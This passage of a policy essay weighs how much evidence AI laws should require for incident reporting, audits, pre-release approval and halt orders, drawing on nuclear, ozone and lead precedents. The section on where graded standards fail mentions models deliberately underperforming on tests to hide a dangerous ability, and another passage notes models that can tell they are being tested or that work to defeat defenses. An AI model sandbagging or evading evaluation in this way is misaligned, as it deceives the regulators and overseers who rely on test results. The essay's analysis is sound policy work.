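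Whether a mistake can be undone matters separately from how much harm it does. Kaivanto draws on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that a society expecting to learn more should hesitate to build on wilderness, because it can build later but cannot restore the land. Publishing a model's weights is similarly permanent, whereas a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. A law could therefore reasonably require less proof to delay the publication of weights than to halt a service that people already use. Delay can also do irreversible harm, if patients die whom the model would have helped to treat.

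Lawmakers need only a plausible danger and some precursor events to justify requiring incident reports, and the break-ins of July 2026 meet that standard. The definition of an incident matters more than the strength of the case for reporting, because a definition as narrow as SB 53's leaves out most near misses.

Before requiring outside audits, a legislature should also have some evidence that auditors would find what companies miss or leave out. METR's investigation of the July break-in provides some. Auditors without reliable methods would mostly add expense, so a law could begin by requiring companies to give auditors access, and set a passing standard once researchers have better tests.

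Requiring approval before release delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, so it needs evidence about the whole class of models it covers. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models would not be enough to justify an approval system meant to stop novices from making viruses, though later models might give a different result. When tests are inconclusive, the government bears the burden of proof if the model can go on sale after a deadline, and the developer bears it if the model must stay off the market. A legislature could use the first rule for models that stay on their developers' computers and the second for models whose weights will be published.

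An order to halt requires evidence about the particular model, such as a controlled trial, a failed safeguard or an incident. A short order can rest on less evidence, because officials can use the time to investigate and can lift it after a few weeks if they were wrong. Longer orders should require more. The FRONTIER Act starts with a short order of this kind, but it sets no higher standard of proof for renewal. A graded standard would make each renewal harder to justify.

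### How well do the precedents transfer?

Nuclear engineers knew how a reactor could melt, even though they argued for decades about how often that would happen, and chemists knew how chlorine destroys ozone. No comparable theory links a model's training to the harm it might do, so a legislature cannot copy numerical limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a 50 percent cut in CFCs. The computing thresholds in frontier AI laws are also numerical, but they measure the computing used to train a model, which, as the example of o1-mini shows, is only loosely related to what the model can do.

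AI is also harder to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan note that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and military confrontation, and worked as well as they did because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. No input to AI is as hard to do without, since the main techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. A Hoover Institution paper adds that compliance with AI limits is harder to verify than compliance with earlier controls on dual-use technology, and that AI's many benefits make restraint politically difficult to sustain. It recommends shaping AI's development rather than trying to prevent it. The ban on funding for mirror bacteria was easy to adopt because hardly anyone was doing the work, whereas frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users.

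AI develops too quickly for a review every four years, like the ozone treaty's, so an AI law also needs triggers that operate between scheduled reviews.

The largest difference between the ozone and AI cases is who holds the evidence. British scientists found the ozone hole with their own instruments, and the companies that made CFCs could not have kept it secret. AI developers know how they trained their models and what went wrong, and they use internal systems that outsiders have never seen. Independent scientists cannot easily repeat the work. Bengio's team reports that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The precedents therefore support reporting and inspection duties more strongly for AI than for ozone, because without them the public may not get the evidence at all.

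AI regulators have an advantage that EPA lacked when it regulated lead. EPA could not expose people to lead and wait for them to fall ill, but researchers can run the same AI model thousands of times in a simulated power grid or laboratory, and repeat the tests after every change. These tests produce results in days, without a catastrophe having to happen first, though the results don't fully predict behavior in the real world, especially if the model can tell that it is in a test.

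### Where the graded standard fails

A graded standard depends on smaller warnings coming before the disaster, and some catastrophes may come without any. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think the good record led engineers to neglect the warnings they had. Worse, an AI model could create a misleading record deliberately. In experiments, researchers have seen models underperform on tests on purpose, and a model that did this to hide a dangerous ability would look safest when officials most needed to stop it. If the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, any standard for a halt will be met too late.

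Resilience helps because it doesn't depend on detecting a dangerous model. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly advises officials to prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it where people may evade the rules. Hospitals with spare capacity and stocks of protective equipment would save lives in an epidemic whether or not anyone had foreseen its cause. Resilience would help much less against an AI system working to defeat the defenses.

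Lawmakers can also lose the time that early, weaker requirements were meant to give them. If a legislature passes only a reporting law and plans to add stronger powers once the reports justify them, the next law may take a year or more to pass, while developers release several new models. The legislature can avoid this delay by writing the later powers into the first law, each with its own evidence requirement. But that makes the law harder to pass, because opponents will judge it by its strongest power.

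Each of twenty inexpensive reporting rules might meet a low evidentiary bar even if the whole set, with its combined cost to a small developer, would not. Agencies would therefore have to apply the test to the whole set as well as to each new rule. The low bar for reporting also creates a risk if officials forget why they set it. Few reports may mean that little has gone wrong, that companies aren't looking for problems, or that the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, and officials can tell which only through audits.
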